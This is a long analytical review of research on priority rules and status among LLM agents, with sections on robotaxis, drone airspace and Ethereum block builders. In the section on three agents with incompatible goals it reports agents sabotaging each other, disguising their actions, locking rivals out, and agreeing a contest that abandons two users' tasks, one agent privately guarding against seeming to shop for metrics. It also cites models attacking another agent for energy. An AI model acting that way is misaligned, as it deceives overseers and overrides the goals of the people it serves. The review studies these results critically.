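
Johnson recommends that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations give all the cars the same cheap software. But to set the random rule's probability to $C/7$, the designer has to know the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the agents know. The rule's advantage under scarcity may come from that information, which a city might not have when cars arrive unpredictably.

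### Programmed groups

Johnson's abstract refers to "opposing tribes that form spontaneously", but the groups came from code outside the language models. Under that code, agents build up loyalty to their current group, leave when their loyalty falls too low, and join the group whose disposition is closest to their own. Johnson also spaced the starting dispositions evenly between 0 and 1. The usual result was two groups of three and one agent on its own. Johnson says it is still an open question whether such agents would form groups without the added code. The "tribes" are therefore not evidence that LLM agents form rankings spontaneously.

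When the resource had room for two agents, grouping cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points compared with the same system without groups. Johnson attributes the drop to small groups limiting how many agents could rush in together. When there was plenty of room, grouping made overload slightly worse.

Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that tended to follow the forecast won 84% of rounds. But the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and the agents that held back won those rounds. Trying to use the resource could win in at most 8.5% of rounds, so the agents that tended to follow the forecast must have won at least 75% of all rounds by staying away. They hardly ever used the resource, so the experiment doesn't show a ranking of access to it.

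Johnson reports that three larger models, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than the small models in a companion test of the same game. These larger models date from 2023 to 2025, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### A flooded queue

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments in which agents had far more freedom. In one, they managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote small programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. A single program making 30 requests a second would take about 22 hours to send that many.

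The agents had little reason to stop sending requests, because a rejected request carries almost no penalty. Each agent does better by asking more often, but together they overload the system.

Anthropic attributes the flood partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model in similar circumstances tend to make the same choice. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started simultaneously gave their separate versions of a program the same name. If agents that collide all wait one second before retrying, they will collide again.

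Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 117 jobs each agent got through, so the experiment doesn't show a ranking among them. One agent could have won most of the places, or the places could have gone to whichever requests happened to arrive at the right moment. The figures come from a single run, so they show that such a flood can happen but not how often.

### Agents that keep to their own files

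Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based game together over 12 hours. Their shared resource was the game's code. To change it, an agent had to submit a proposal. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 proposals and those running on Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but few became part of the game. Often the proposals conflicted with each other and the agents abandoned them.

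Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their proposals accepted, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Working in separate files avoids conflict without any priority ordering as long as the work divides neatly, but it is less useful when two agents need to change the same file. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 (dated to June in Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026) combined a high acceptance rate with a good deal of work on shared files.

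Anthropic tried telling the agents only to form teams, giving them set roles, and naming one agent chief executive. The choice among these approaches made little difference, and all the games were bad.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

In one of the August experiments, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), so the agents couldn't divide the work. At first, none of them had any information that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

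All the models quickly treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the results into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent shuts the others out of the system.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refuse to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict.
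- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

Anthropic reports that 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce. For the other models, its text describes the general pattern without giving exact shares.

| Model | Released | How the 120 runs ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Most by force or not settled |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Most by force or not settled |
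| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Most settled within two hours, some by force and then a truce |
| Opus 4.8 | By August 2026 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | By August 2026 | 98% truce, in some cases after force |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview dates the model to April. The August results don't cover Claude Opus 5.5 because Anthropic introduced it on 22 September, in a separate *System Card* (2026).

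The newer models were better at ending the conflict, but agents running on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes shut the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may use force sooner. The 98% figure does not show these lockouts because it records only how each run ended.

When the agents used force, one of them won, at least for the rest of the run. That win could have become a lasting priority order if the same agents had kept working together, because an agent that controls access to a system can keep its advantage without fighting again. But the runs ended after four hours, and each new run began with fresh copies of the agents.

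*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an older experiment that put two agents in a simulated world with little energy and no food. Either agent could share its energy or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%, and the two Claude models never did. When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each is based on only six trials. Because an attack leaves only one survivor, it cannot lead to a lasting relationship in which one agent yields to the other.

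### Truces and contests

The truces between agents in Anthropic's experiments varied widely. In many, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which left the choice of language to the people who had given the conflicting instructions.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to write the program in all three languages, measure each version's performance, and keep the best. In the example Anthropic describes, the agent assigned to Rust proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping" (choosing a test to suit itself). The other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

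*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, objects that this kind of truce leaves two of the three users with nothing they asked for. It argues that agents should not be able to replace their users' goals by agreeing among themselves. The objection is strong because Anthropic counts a contest that ends this way as a truce, just as it does one that ends in a request for human help. A high rate of truces therefore doesn't show that the agents served their users well.

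The commentary also points out that the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents full administrative control of the machines. Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired the test, but the rates don't measure how often such conflicts occur outside it. All the agents were copies of Claude models, and agents from different companies might find it harder to agree.

A contest of this kind settles only one dispute. The losing agents gave up this program, but they did not agree to let the Rust agent go first in future. If agents often had the same dispute and always settled it with a speed test, the agent with the fastest language would keep winning, and the test would work like a convention that favours one role. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether that would happen, because the agents never met again.

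## Experiments on status and influence among LLM agents

In the dispute over programming languages that Anthropic staged, the agent that proposed a speed test influenced the other two but had no authority over them. Researchers have studied influence among LLM agents either by giving agents different ranks and measuring who defers, or by giving them no ranks and seeing whether a few agents or options gain influence anyway.

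### A senior and a junior

In 1972 the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues published an experiment in which enlisted US Air Force men judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. The researchers told some of the men that their unseen partner was an officer. Those men gave up their own answers more often, although military rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapted the experiment for pairs of LLM agents:

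1. Both agents read the same film review and rate it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive).
2. They learn each other's status.
3. They see both ratings.
4. Each may keep or change its own rating, after reading a reminder that a partner's judgment can be useful.

An agent counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, and others combined GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model from November 2023. The results cover about 500 trials per condition, although the methods chapter lists 50.

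| Pair | Status | First agent deferred | Second agent deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano and nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Nano and nano | First is senior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | Not mentioned | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | Nano is senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

When the agents ran on identical models, the labels produced a gap of 35 percentage points. The prompts called one agent the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgment took precedence. In a pilot that described only credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points, which chance could easily explain. The agents in the main experiment were therefore probably following an instruction about whose view should count. If so, the result is closer to fixed precedence than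 to the deference that Berger's airmen showed without such an instruction.

Barkett concludes that when the models differed in capability, capability mattered more than the status label. GPT-3.5 deferred in about three quarters of trials regardless of its status, and nano did not defer more when GPT-3.5 was labeled the senior.

The table doesn't fit this conclusion well. If the agents had responded to capability, nano should have deferred less than GPT-3.5 when neither had higher status, but both deferred about 76% of the time. When the prompts didn't mention status, each agent saw only a number from its partner and had little basis for judging which of them was more capable.

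The way the experiment counts deference suggests a simpler explanation, in which capability plays no part. An agent can't move towards its partner if they gave the same rating at the start, and two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do. Suppose nano always disagreed with GPT-3.5 but disagreed with its own copy on only 57% of the reviews. If it gave way in 76% of disagreements with either partner, it would defer to its copy in 43% of all trials, almost exactly the observed rate.

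GPT-3.5 may also have ignored the labels because it was worse at following instructions about roles. None of the six conditions paired a senior GPT-3.5 agent with a junior one, which would have tested this. The clearest finding from the mixed pairs is that nano kept its own rating much more often when its prompt made it the senior.

Both models were old and small by the standards of late 2026. Each pair met for a single review, so the experiment shows how two agents respond to a label at a first meeting, but not whether they would form a lasting ranking.

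### Busy agents and busy claims

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) looked for concentration among agents without assigned seniority. They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. All the agents in a group had the same model, instructions and tools. The researchers counted each intermediate result an agent produced as a "claim". Other agents could revise the claim, contradict it, merge it with others or hand out subtasks based on it.

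In large groups, the busiest tenth of the active agents did up to about 34% of the work. The researchers compare this with an equal share of 10%, but chance alone would produce some inequality. If 100 agents produced an average of ten claims each at random, the busiest tenth would produce about 16% of them. The observed share is well above that, though the gap is smaller than the comparison with an equal share suggests.

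To explain the concentration, Venkatesh and Cui propose that agents prefer to work on claims that already have a lot of activity. If agents have already responded to claim $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, the probability that an agent works on it next is

$$P(i) = \frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. Suppose one claim has eight responses and another has two. If $\beta$ is 0, each has an even chance of getting the next response. If $\beta$ is 1, the busier claim has an 80% chance, and if $\beta$ is 2, 94%. Agents that contribute early to a popular claim keep getting drawn back to it, so their share of the work grows. Across the experimental conditions, the estimated $\beta$ and the top tenth's share had a correlation of 0.97, and the preference for busy claims grew stronger in larger groups.

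This feedback resembles the winner-loser effect in Bonabeau and colleagues' model, except that the history belongs to the claims.

"Elite" is a misleading name for the busiest agents, because the measure records how active they are, not whether others defer to them. An agent that objects to everything makes many claims and may count as elite even if no other agent changes course because of it. Reinforcement was stronger when agents were all connected to each other or to a central hub than when they formed a chain or a tree, so part of the concentration depends on the communication layout the researchers chose.

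The concentration hurt the groups' work. Agents in large groups kept opening new lines of work without combining the results as often. Small groups with short chains of activity made about 21 merges for every 100 steps that expanded the work, compared with seven in the largest chains among 512 agents. When Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that sent agents to merge existing work once merging had fallen too far behind, the busiest agents' share fell and task success rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and the network.

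### Who decides what others do

A measure of influence should show whether agents act on what another agent wants. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this with a simulated village of 18 agents. Six belonged to one family, six to another and six to none. In each of 30 rounds, the agents formed communities, made speeches and proposed how they and others should divide their labour among three goods. Each agent then chose its own work, and each community pooled its output and shared it out.

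The researchers defined an agent's authority by how closely other agents' final choices matched its proposals to them. If agent A proposes that B spend 70% of its time on one good and B does so, A gains authority. If B does something very different, A's authority score is close to 0. An agent that proposes nothing to others scores 0.

Authority was uneven throughout the 30 rounds. The number of agents an agent made proposals to strongly predicted its authority, with standardised coefficients of 0.82 when everyone had the same skills and 0.78 when each group specialised in a different good. The complexity of an agent's speeches, its accumulated earnings and how warmly it regarded its community had no reliable effect of their own. Ji and colleagues interpret these results as agents gaining power by controlling the agenda.

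Some of this relationship follows from the definition, because an agent that makes no proposals can't have authority. A match also doesn't prove influence, because the villagers soon settled into specialised roles and an agent could score well by proposing that everybody carry on as before. Measuring influence would require comparing what B does after A's proposal with what B would have done without it, for example by withholding some proposals at random.

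An uneven spread of authority is also compatible with different agents leading in different rounds, which would not amount to a lasting ranking.

Ji and colleagues also built in much of the social structure. The software assigned the families and had each agent score others' actions for respect and for attempts to command, and rate its closeness to every other agent from 1 to 5. When skills were equal, only 6.9% of proposals crossed from one family to the other, though 24% of all possible pairs were from different families.

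The researchers removed the modules for emotion, moral judgment and social identity to see how much the results depended on them. Average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3, from 0.186 to 0.056, and by 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Without the modules, agents directed more proposals at themselves, which lowers authority by definition. The paper's figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini are identical on every measure in this comparison that applies to agents both with and without the modules, so it is safer not to count them as independent confirmations.

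Ji and colleagues present the drop as evidence that their architecture, rather than a general tendency of the models, produces the social structure. If they are right, ordinary LLM agents without such modules should form much weaker rankings of influence.

### Herding without leaders

In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Matthew Salganik and colleagues let people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers ran several "worlds", each with its own download counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

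Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent had an invented personal background and favourite genres. It saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, the researchers created three kinds of world:

- **Independent:** 1,440 agents saw no information about others' choices.
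- **Weak influence:** in each of eight worlds, 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had, with the titles in random order.
- **Strong influence:** in another eight worlds of 720 agents, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

To measure herding, they compared each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, $p_i$, with its share in the independent world, $q_i$:

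$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The result is 0 when the shares are the same and rises quickly as they move apart. If agents would independently recommend two songs equally often, a 60–40 split gives 0.02 and an 80–20 split gives 0.19.

On average, the LLM groups diverged about nine times as far as the human groups under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and all 13 under strong influence.

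Human groups also corrected themselves more reliably than LLM groups. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices in the second half matched the songs' independent appeal better than choices in the first half. Among the LLM groups under strong influence, the average change was close to zero. These groups might have corrected themselves over a longer period, but the experiment didn't test that.

The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The comparison between worlds is much firmer, because the models, songs and procedure were the same in each. The divergence must have come from the visible counts and, under strong influence, also from the order of the list.

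More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, was more than eight times as large. The newest models in late 2026 may therefore herd less than most of those in the experiment, at least on simple tasks. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, incentives and direct persuasion could increase herding.

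Each agent acted once, anonymously, and influence accumulated in the songs, so the experiment doesn't rank agents. But the early agents shaped what later agents saw. If the same agent always spoke first in a group that showed running totals, its place in the queue could give it lasting influence. The priority ordering for access would then also rank agents by influence.

### Groups that ignored rank or knowledge

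In Anthropic's game-building experiment, one set of instructions named an agent chief executive and told the other agents to take assignments from it. The group performed about as well under these instructions as under the other two sets.

This is limited evidence against the idea that LLM agents readily turn a title into an effective hierarchy. Anthropic's charts combine the three sets of instructions and don't show separate results for the groups with a chief executive. The agents may have ignored their leader, or followed it and still built a bad game. To distinguish these cases, Anthropic would need to report how often agents carried out their assignments.

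Knowing more didn't guarantee influence either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have changed the decision. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Either the agents with the decisive facts didn't mention them, or they failed to persuade the rest.

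### A ranking that agents could see

Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, reports that a hierarchy of attention arose among identical LLM agents drawing a picture together. The 9 to 25 agents each controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels and could see the whole canvas. The instructions didn't say what the picture should look like.

In the last of four phases, the software scored how well each agent predicted the effect of its own changes on the whole picture. It showed everyone the ranking and let agents give more attention to the best predictors. Some agents then led while others copied them. The leaders changed when a new pattern spread from another part of the canvas.

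Auber asks whether the visible ranking produced this hierarchy instead of revealing it. This is plausible, because the software identified the best predictors and gave the other agents a way to follow them. An earlier phase offers some evidence against it, since some agents attracted more imitation than others before any ranking existed. But in that phase agents were instructed to copy a neighbour whenever they couldn't describe the picture within a word limit, and some inequality would have arisen even if they had picked neighbours at random. Auber also acknowledges that an agent's position on the canvas could have affected who led.

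Auber proposes running the experiment again without visible scores. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to establish whether the same agents tended to lead as patterns changed.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation in which LLM agents search for food, raises a similar doubt. The researchers gave the agents personality traits, including one for dominance, which they added partly to offset the models' cooperative habits. One agent left a note that read "This area is under my control." Displays of dominance were most common in runs with plentiful food and longer memory. They were less common in runs with the same memory but scarce food, so longer memory alone doesn't explain the difference. Since the researchers supplied the dominance trait, these displays are weak evidence that LLM agents seek rank on their own.

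### Imitation or feedback

LLM agents might form rankings of influence for two main reasons. The first is imitation. Models learn from text in which trainees often defer to experts and employees to managers, so a model may continue the pattern when it reads a similar title. The second is feedback. An agent or idea gains a little support by chance, others notice and add to it, and the early lead grows.

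Imitation should affect who leads from the first meeting, and an agent's title should predict whether it leads. Feedback needs time and a visible history, and restarting the same group should produce different leaders.

Barkett's pairs had no history, so feedback can't explain the gap between senior and junior. But the models may just have obeyed the prompt, and the small gap in the pilot is hard to explain by imitation, since people in the training text often defer to credentials too. In the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, none of the models had a title, and feedback clearly amplified the early choices. Yet the models may have learned from human writing to recommend popular songs. DeepSeek-R1, the only model whose reasoning the researchers examined, mentioned popularity in every log. Imitation can therefore produce the habit that starts the feedback.

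Agents can form some kinds of ranking without being trained on human text. The small networks that Rachum and colleagues trained had no such text in their training and still formed ranks of access, but they did so by learning from reward as they played, which LLM agents usually don't do.

To separate the explanations, researchers could give agents titles at random without telling any of them to defer. They would ask the group a long series of questions and measure how much each agent's answers changed the others' answers. Some groups would see whose answers had won support in the past, and others would not. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with a model trained on text without examples of rank and deference.

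| | Past support hidden | Past support visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training text** | A ranking by title points to imitation | A ranking could come from either |
| **Text about rank removed** | Neither explanation predicts a ranking | A ranking by early success points to feedback |

Barkett suggests part of this test, a comparison with models trained without the social psychology literature. That would show whether models are repeating the results of published experiments, but the training data would still include novels, emails and staff manuals in which juniors defer to seniors. Removing all of those would take out much of ordinary language and might make the model worse at the task itself, so a fair comparison would need another model that had lost the same amount of unrelated text.

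Researchers could run the experiment in the top row of the table with existing models at modest cost. The results would already be useful to people who run groups of agents. If titles determine who leads, an operator can change the ranking by editing the prompts. If visible support determines who leads, the operator could hide the running totals until every agent has answered.

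## Priority rules in working systems

Machines from competing companies already follow written priority rules when they interact on streets, in low-level airspace and on blockchains, and the companies have money at stake. In laboratory studies, by contrast, researchers choose both the agents and the rule. The evidence from these working systems concerns driving software, flight planners and trading bots, so it is much more informative about how fixed priority rules hold up in use than about how LLM agents would behave.

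### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic signals went dark. California requires drivers to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every car stops and the first to arrive goes first. If two arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. The state wrote the rule for human drivers, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programmed its cars to follow it.

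As written, the rule gives nobody priority when four cars arrive together from four directions, because each has another car on its right and should yield. People usually get out of this by waving somebody through or edging forward. This gap doesn't seem to have caused the trouble in December, though. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, reports that Waymo cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

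The stalled cars got stuck at an earlier step. Before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out, a Waymo car may request a "confirmation check" from the company's remote staff. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars stood waiting for a response. Waymo accepts that these delays added to the congestion. It had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the waits, so outsiders can't calculate how often the procedure failed.

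Much of the disruption fell on other road users. A car that stops when it is unsure lowers its own risk of a crash, but in a junction it also blocks the drivers who should go first. Fortune (2025) reports that the scale of the disruption concerned Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

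Waymo then announced a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued that the company should be much more forthcoming about such traffic jams.

Three Waymo cars also had a standoff that month, but it followed a collision. Cars may stay put after a crash for reasons unrelated to which car should go first, so the incident is weak evidence of deadlock.

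More gridlock involving Waymo cars followed on 4 July 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Giving priority by order of arrival doesn't solve that problem, because a stalled car can block an ambulance without taking its turn.

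### Right of way for drones

Under current US rules, a small drone gives way to every other aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Under this rule, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The exceptions include aircraft using airports and heliports, aircraft in the controlled airspace around busy airports, and aircraft over the most densely populated areas.

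The proposal makes sense given what a drone can detect. It can steer clear of an aircraft that transmits its position, but one that doesn't is much harder to avoid. But the pilot of that aircraft has to spot a small drone by eye, and a right-of-way rule fails if the side that must yield doesn't notice the other. Pilots of light aircraft without transmitters would therefore lose most, because they would have to buy equipment or give way to drones they may not see. Air traffic controllers could seldom help, because most drone operators fly below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace (DroneXL, 2026).

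The rule was not final as of 3 December 2026, four days before Congress's deadline. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 and took further comments until 11 February 2026, focused on right of way and on how drones detect and avoid other aircraft, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final draft since July. Congress's audit office has found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

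### Reserving airspace by filing first

Right-of-way rules decide which aircraft gives way when two meet in flight. Drone operators file their planned routes in advance to prevent most of these encounters, and a traffic service checks each new plan against those it has already accepted. The usual rule is first come, first served, which European regulations require.

A drone operator can claim airspace from its office by filing a flight plan early, whereas a car has to reach a four-way stop before it can have priority. In *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*, Evans, Egorov and Munn simulated two delivery companies with warehouses 12 km apart and overlapping delivery areas. The company that filed first kept its plan, and the other had to delay its departure until the route was clear. One company always filed at the moment it wanted to leave, while the other filed up to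 30 minutes ahead.

In light traffic, with 25 requests an hour from each company, average delays never exceeded nine seconds. With 250 requests an hour and a 30-minute head start, the early filer waited just over 30 minutes on average and the late filer more than an hour and 45 minutes. When both filed at departure time, their delays were similar. A simulation of air taxis produced the same pattern, with the early filer waiting about one minute and the late filer more than 20 minutes.

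These delays are probably longer than real ones, because the simulated planner could postpone flights but not reroute them. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since any early claim leaves fewer options for those who come later.

To score fairness, Evans and colleagues turned each company's average delay into a cost, $P$, and compared two kinds of average. Leaving out a tiny constant, the score for two companies is

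$$E = \frac{\sqrt{P_1P_2}}{(P_1+P_2)/2}$$

which is 1 when the costs are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The choice of cost matters a great deal. If cost simply equals delay, waits of 30 and 105 minutes score 0.83. The researchers instead assumed that cost rises roughly with the square of any delay over five minutes, and the score for heavy traffic then fell below 0.6.

With cost equal to delay, light traffic scored 0.35, much worse than heavy traffic, although no one's average wait exceeded nine seconds. The score was low because it depends on the ratio between the delays, and the early filer's delay was close to zero. A regulator who watched only this score would wrongly intervene in light traffic.

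How early an operator can file depends largely on its type of business. A company that restocks shops every morning knows its flights the day before, but one that delivers hot meals or urgent medicine doesn't. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) notes that some people consider first come, first served fair because anyone can be first, while others consider it unfair to operators with short planning horizons. People also disagree about whether auctions, the remedy for exaggerated urgency discussed earlier, are fair, because operators differ in wealth.

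An operator can also file a flight plan it doesn't intend to fly. In an interview with Aviation Today (2023), Dr Campbell of Airbus described operators that reserve so much of an area that others can't plan flights there, even though the operators' own flights may not take place.

When US authorities allocated scarce landing slots by estimated time of arrival, airlines similarly stopped disclosing delays and cancellations, as Evans and colleagues recount. The authorities then let an airline keep the slot of a cancelled or delayed flight and use it for another, so the airline no longer lost its place by reporting a delay or cancellation. At the most congested airports, the authorities give preference for new slots to carriers that have used slots for long enough, which amounts to a deliberate ranking by seniority.

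### When the faster connection wins

Evans and colleagues suggest limiting how early a filing can earn priority. If the limit is, say, ten minutes before departure, every operator that wants a busy route will file exactly ten minutes ahead, and the order will depend on whose message arrives first.

At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Jessen (2025) simulated such a rush in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*. Two traffic services shared one database of accepted flights. If the database changed while a service was checking a new plan, the service had to restart the check, up to five times. A plan could therefore lose to one submitted later whose check finished sooner.

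In the simulation, a sudden airspace restriction forced the services to replan 40 flights at almost the same time. One flight from the first service never got a place under normal conditions. When Jessen slowed the second service's connection, that flight's chances improved, although its route and urgency had not changed. The experiment followed only one flight in one scenario, so it shows that connection speed can decide which flights get a place, but not how often this would happen. A service could seek an advantage by moving its computers closer to the database.

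The rush also affected a drone already in the air. It had 60 seconds to get a new plan approved before it had to declare a contingency, which could mean ending the flight early. When the 40 requests came within 30 seconds, the slower checks took almost 30 seconds, about half the time available. The drone in the air had no priority over those still on the ground. Jessen concludes that the system needs a way to synchronise or rank requests.

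A system without priorities can still produce inequality. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) compares ways for aircraft to resolve conflicts among themselves. One method uses no ranking, but if the same aircraft meet at the same positions every day, the same ones keep making the longer detours. Methods with priorities can correct this by giving an aircraft a higher rank on its next flight after a long detour. Without ranks, the aircraft would have to fly at different times or on different routes to even out the detours.

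Researchers have done little work on any of this. CNA (2023), a US research organisation, found only limited studies of airspace fairness between drone operators, and the results from Evans and colleagues and from Jessen all come from simulations. Blockchains provide several years of records showing what happens when competitors pursue priority for profit.

### Bidding for a place in a block

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. It grows one block at a time, and the transactions in a block take effect in order. Suppose a digital coin costs $100 on one exchange and $103 on another. The first trading bot to buy at $100 and sell at $103 closes the price gap, so a bot whose transaction comes next can no longer profit. The second bot's transaction fails, or "reverts", and it may still have to pay a fee.

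"Flash Boys 2.0", a 2019 paper by Philip Daian and colleagues, described these races on the Ethereum blockchain. Bots outbid one another on fees within seconds, because the miners who assembled blocks generally put the transactions with the highest fees first. The researchers called the profit available from choosing the order "miner extractable value" and warned that it could grow large enough to tempt miners into undermining the blockchain.

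Ethereum no longer uses miners, and most of its blocks now come from a chain of auctions. Bot operators, called searchers, send groups of transactions to specialist builders with a payment. Each builder arranges a whole block and makes an offer to the proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add the next block. The proposer takes the highest offer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) that more than 92.5% of blocks were produced this way as of December 2025. The organisation Flashbots introduced the software for these auctions, partly to stop the profits of transaction ordering from concentrating power among proposers.

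The builders became concentrated instead:

| Period | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | No builder above 20% |
| September 2024 | Two builders together, 87.7% |
| October 2024 to August 2025 | Three builders together, about 90% |
| January 2026 | BuilderNet, a newcomer, 25.5% |

Another measure squares each builder's percentage share and adds the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal firms score 3,333. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) calculates a score of 3,186 for Ethereum's builders from January 2024 to April 2025, which is about as concentrated as a market with three equal firms.

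Beaverbuild, one of the leading builders, helped to launch BuilderNet, whose members share the transactions they receive. Zhang and colleagues found that these transactions came from nearly the same sources as Beaverbuild's. BuilderNet therefore seems mainly to have absorbed Beaverbuild's share rather than adding new competition.

### How the leading builders stay ahead

A builder whose offer is 0.001 ether (Ethereum's currency) below the best one earns nothing from that block. Small advantages therefore decide who wins, which is the condition under which Landau's formulas give a perfect ranking. These advantages also grow, because searchers prefer builders that win often, and a builder wins more often when it has transactions that its rivals don't. Zhang and colleagues identified 75 sources of transactions that strongly favoured particular builders. Between September 2023 and August 2025,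 these sources supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading.

The result is a lasting hierarchy among builders in access to the right to fill blocks, and those at the top also decide the order of everyone else's transactions. Ethereum's rules do not designate these builders. A newcomer with equally good software struggles because it has too few transactions to win blocks, and searchers have little reason to send it more until it wins them.

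Zhang and colleagues conclude that separating builders from proposers inevitably causes this concentration, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Market share and exclusive transactions rose together while the leaders were establishing themselves, but a correlation can't show which came first, and there is no version of Ethereum under another rule to compare it with. Exclusive deals also stopped tracking the leaders' market shares after October 2024, which suggests that the leaders' position was by then enough to attract searchers.

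### From speed to money on Arbitrum and Base

Arbitrum, a faster network built on top of Ethereum, originally processed transactions in order of arrival, and bots competed for the fastest connection. In April 2025 it added Timeboost, which sold access to an "express lane" in a second-price auction every minute. All other transactions waited an extra 200 milliseconds, so the winner could react up to 200 milliseconds later than a rival and still go first.

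The auction reset the order every minute, but a few companies won almost every time. Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, examined 494,608 auctions up to April 2026 and found that three companies had won 99.74% of them. The auctions averaged only 2.43 bids each. From mid-February 2026, one company, Kairos, won about 91% of them and sold places in the lane to others, including its two main rivals.

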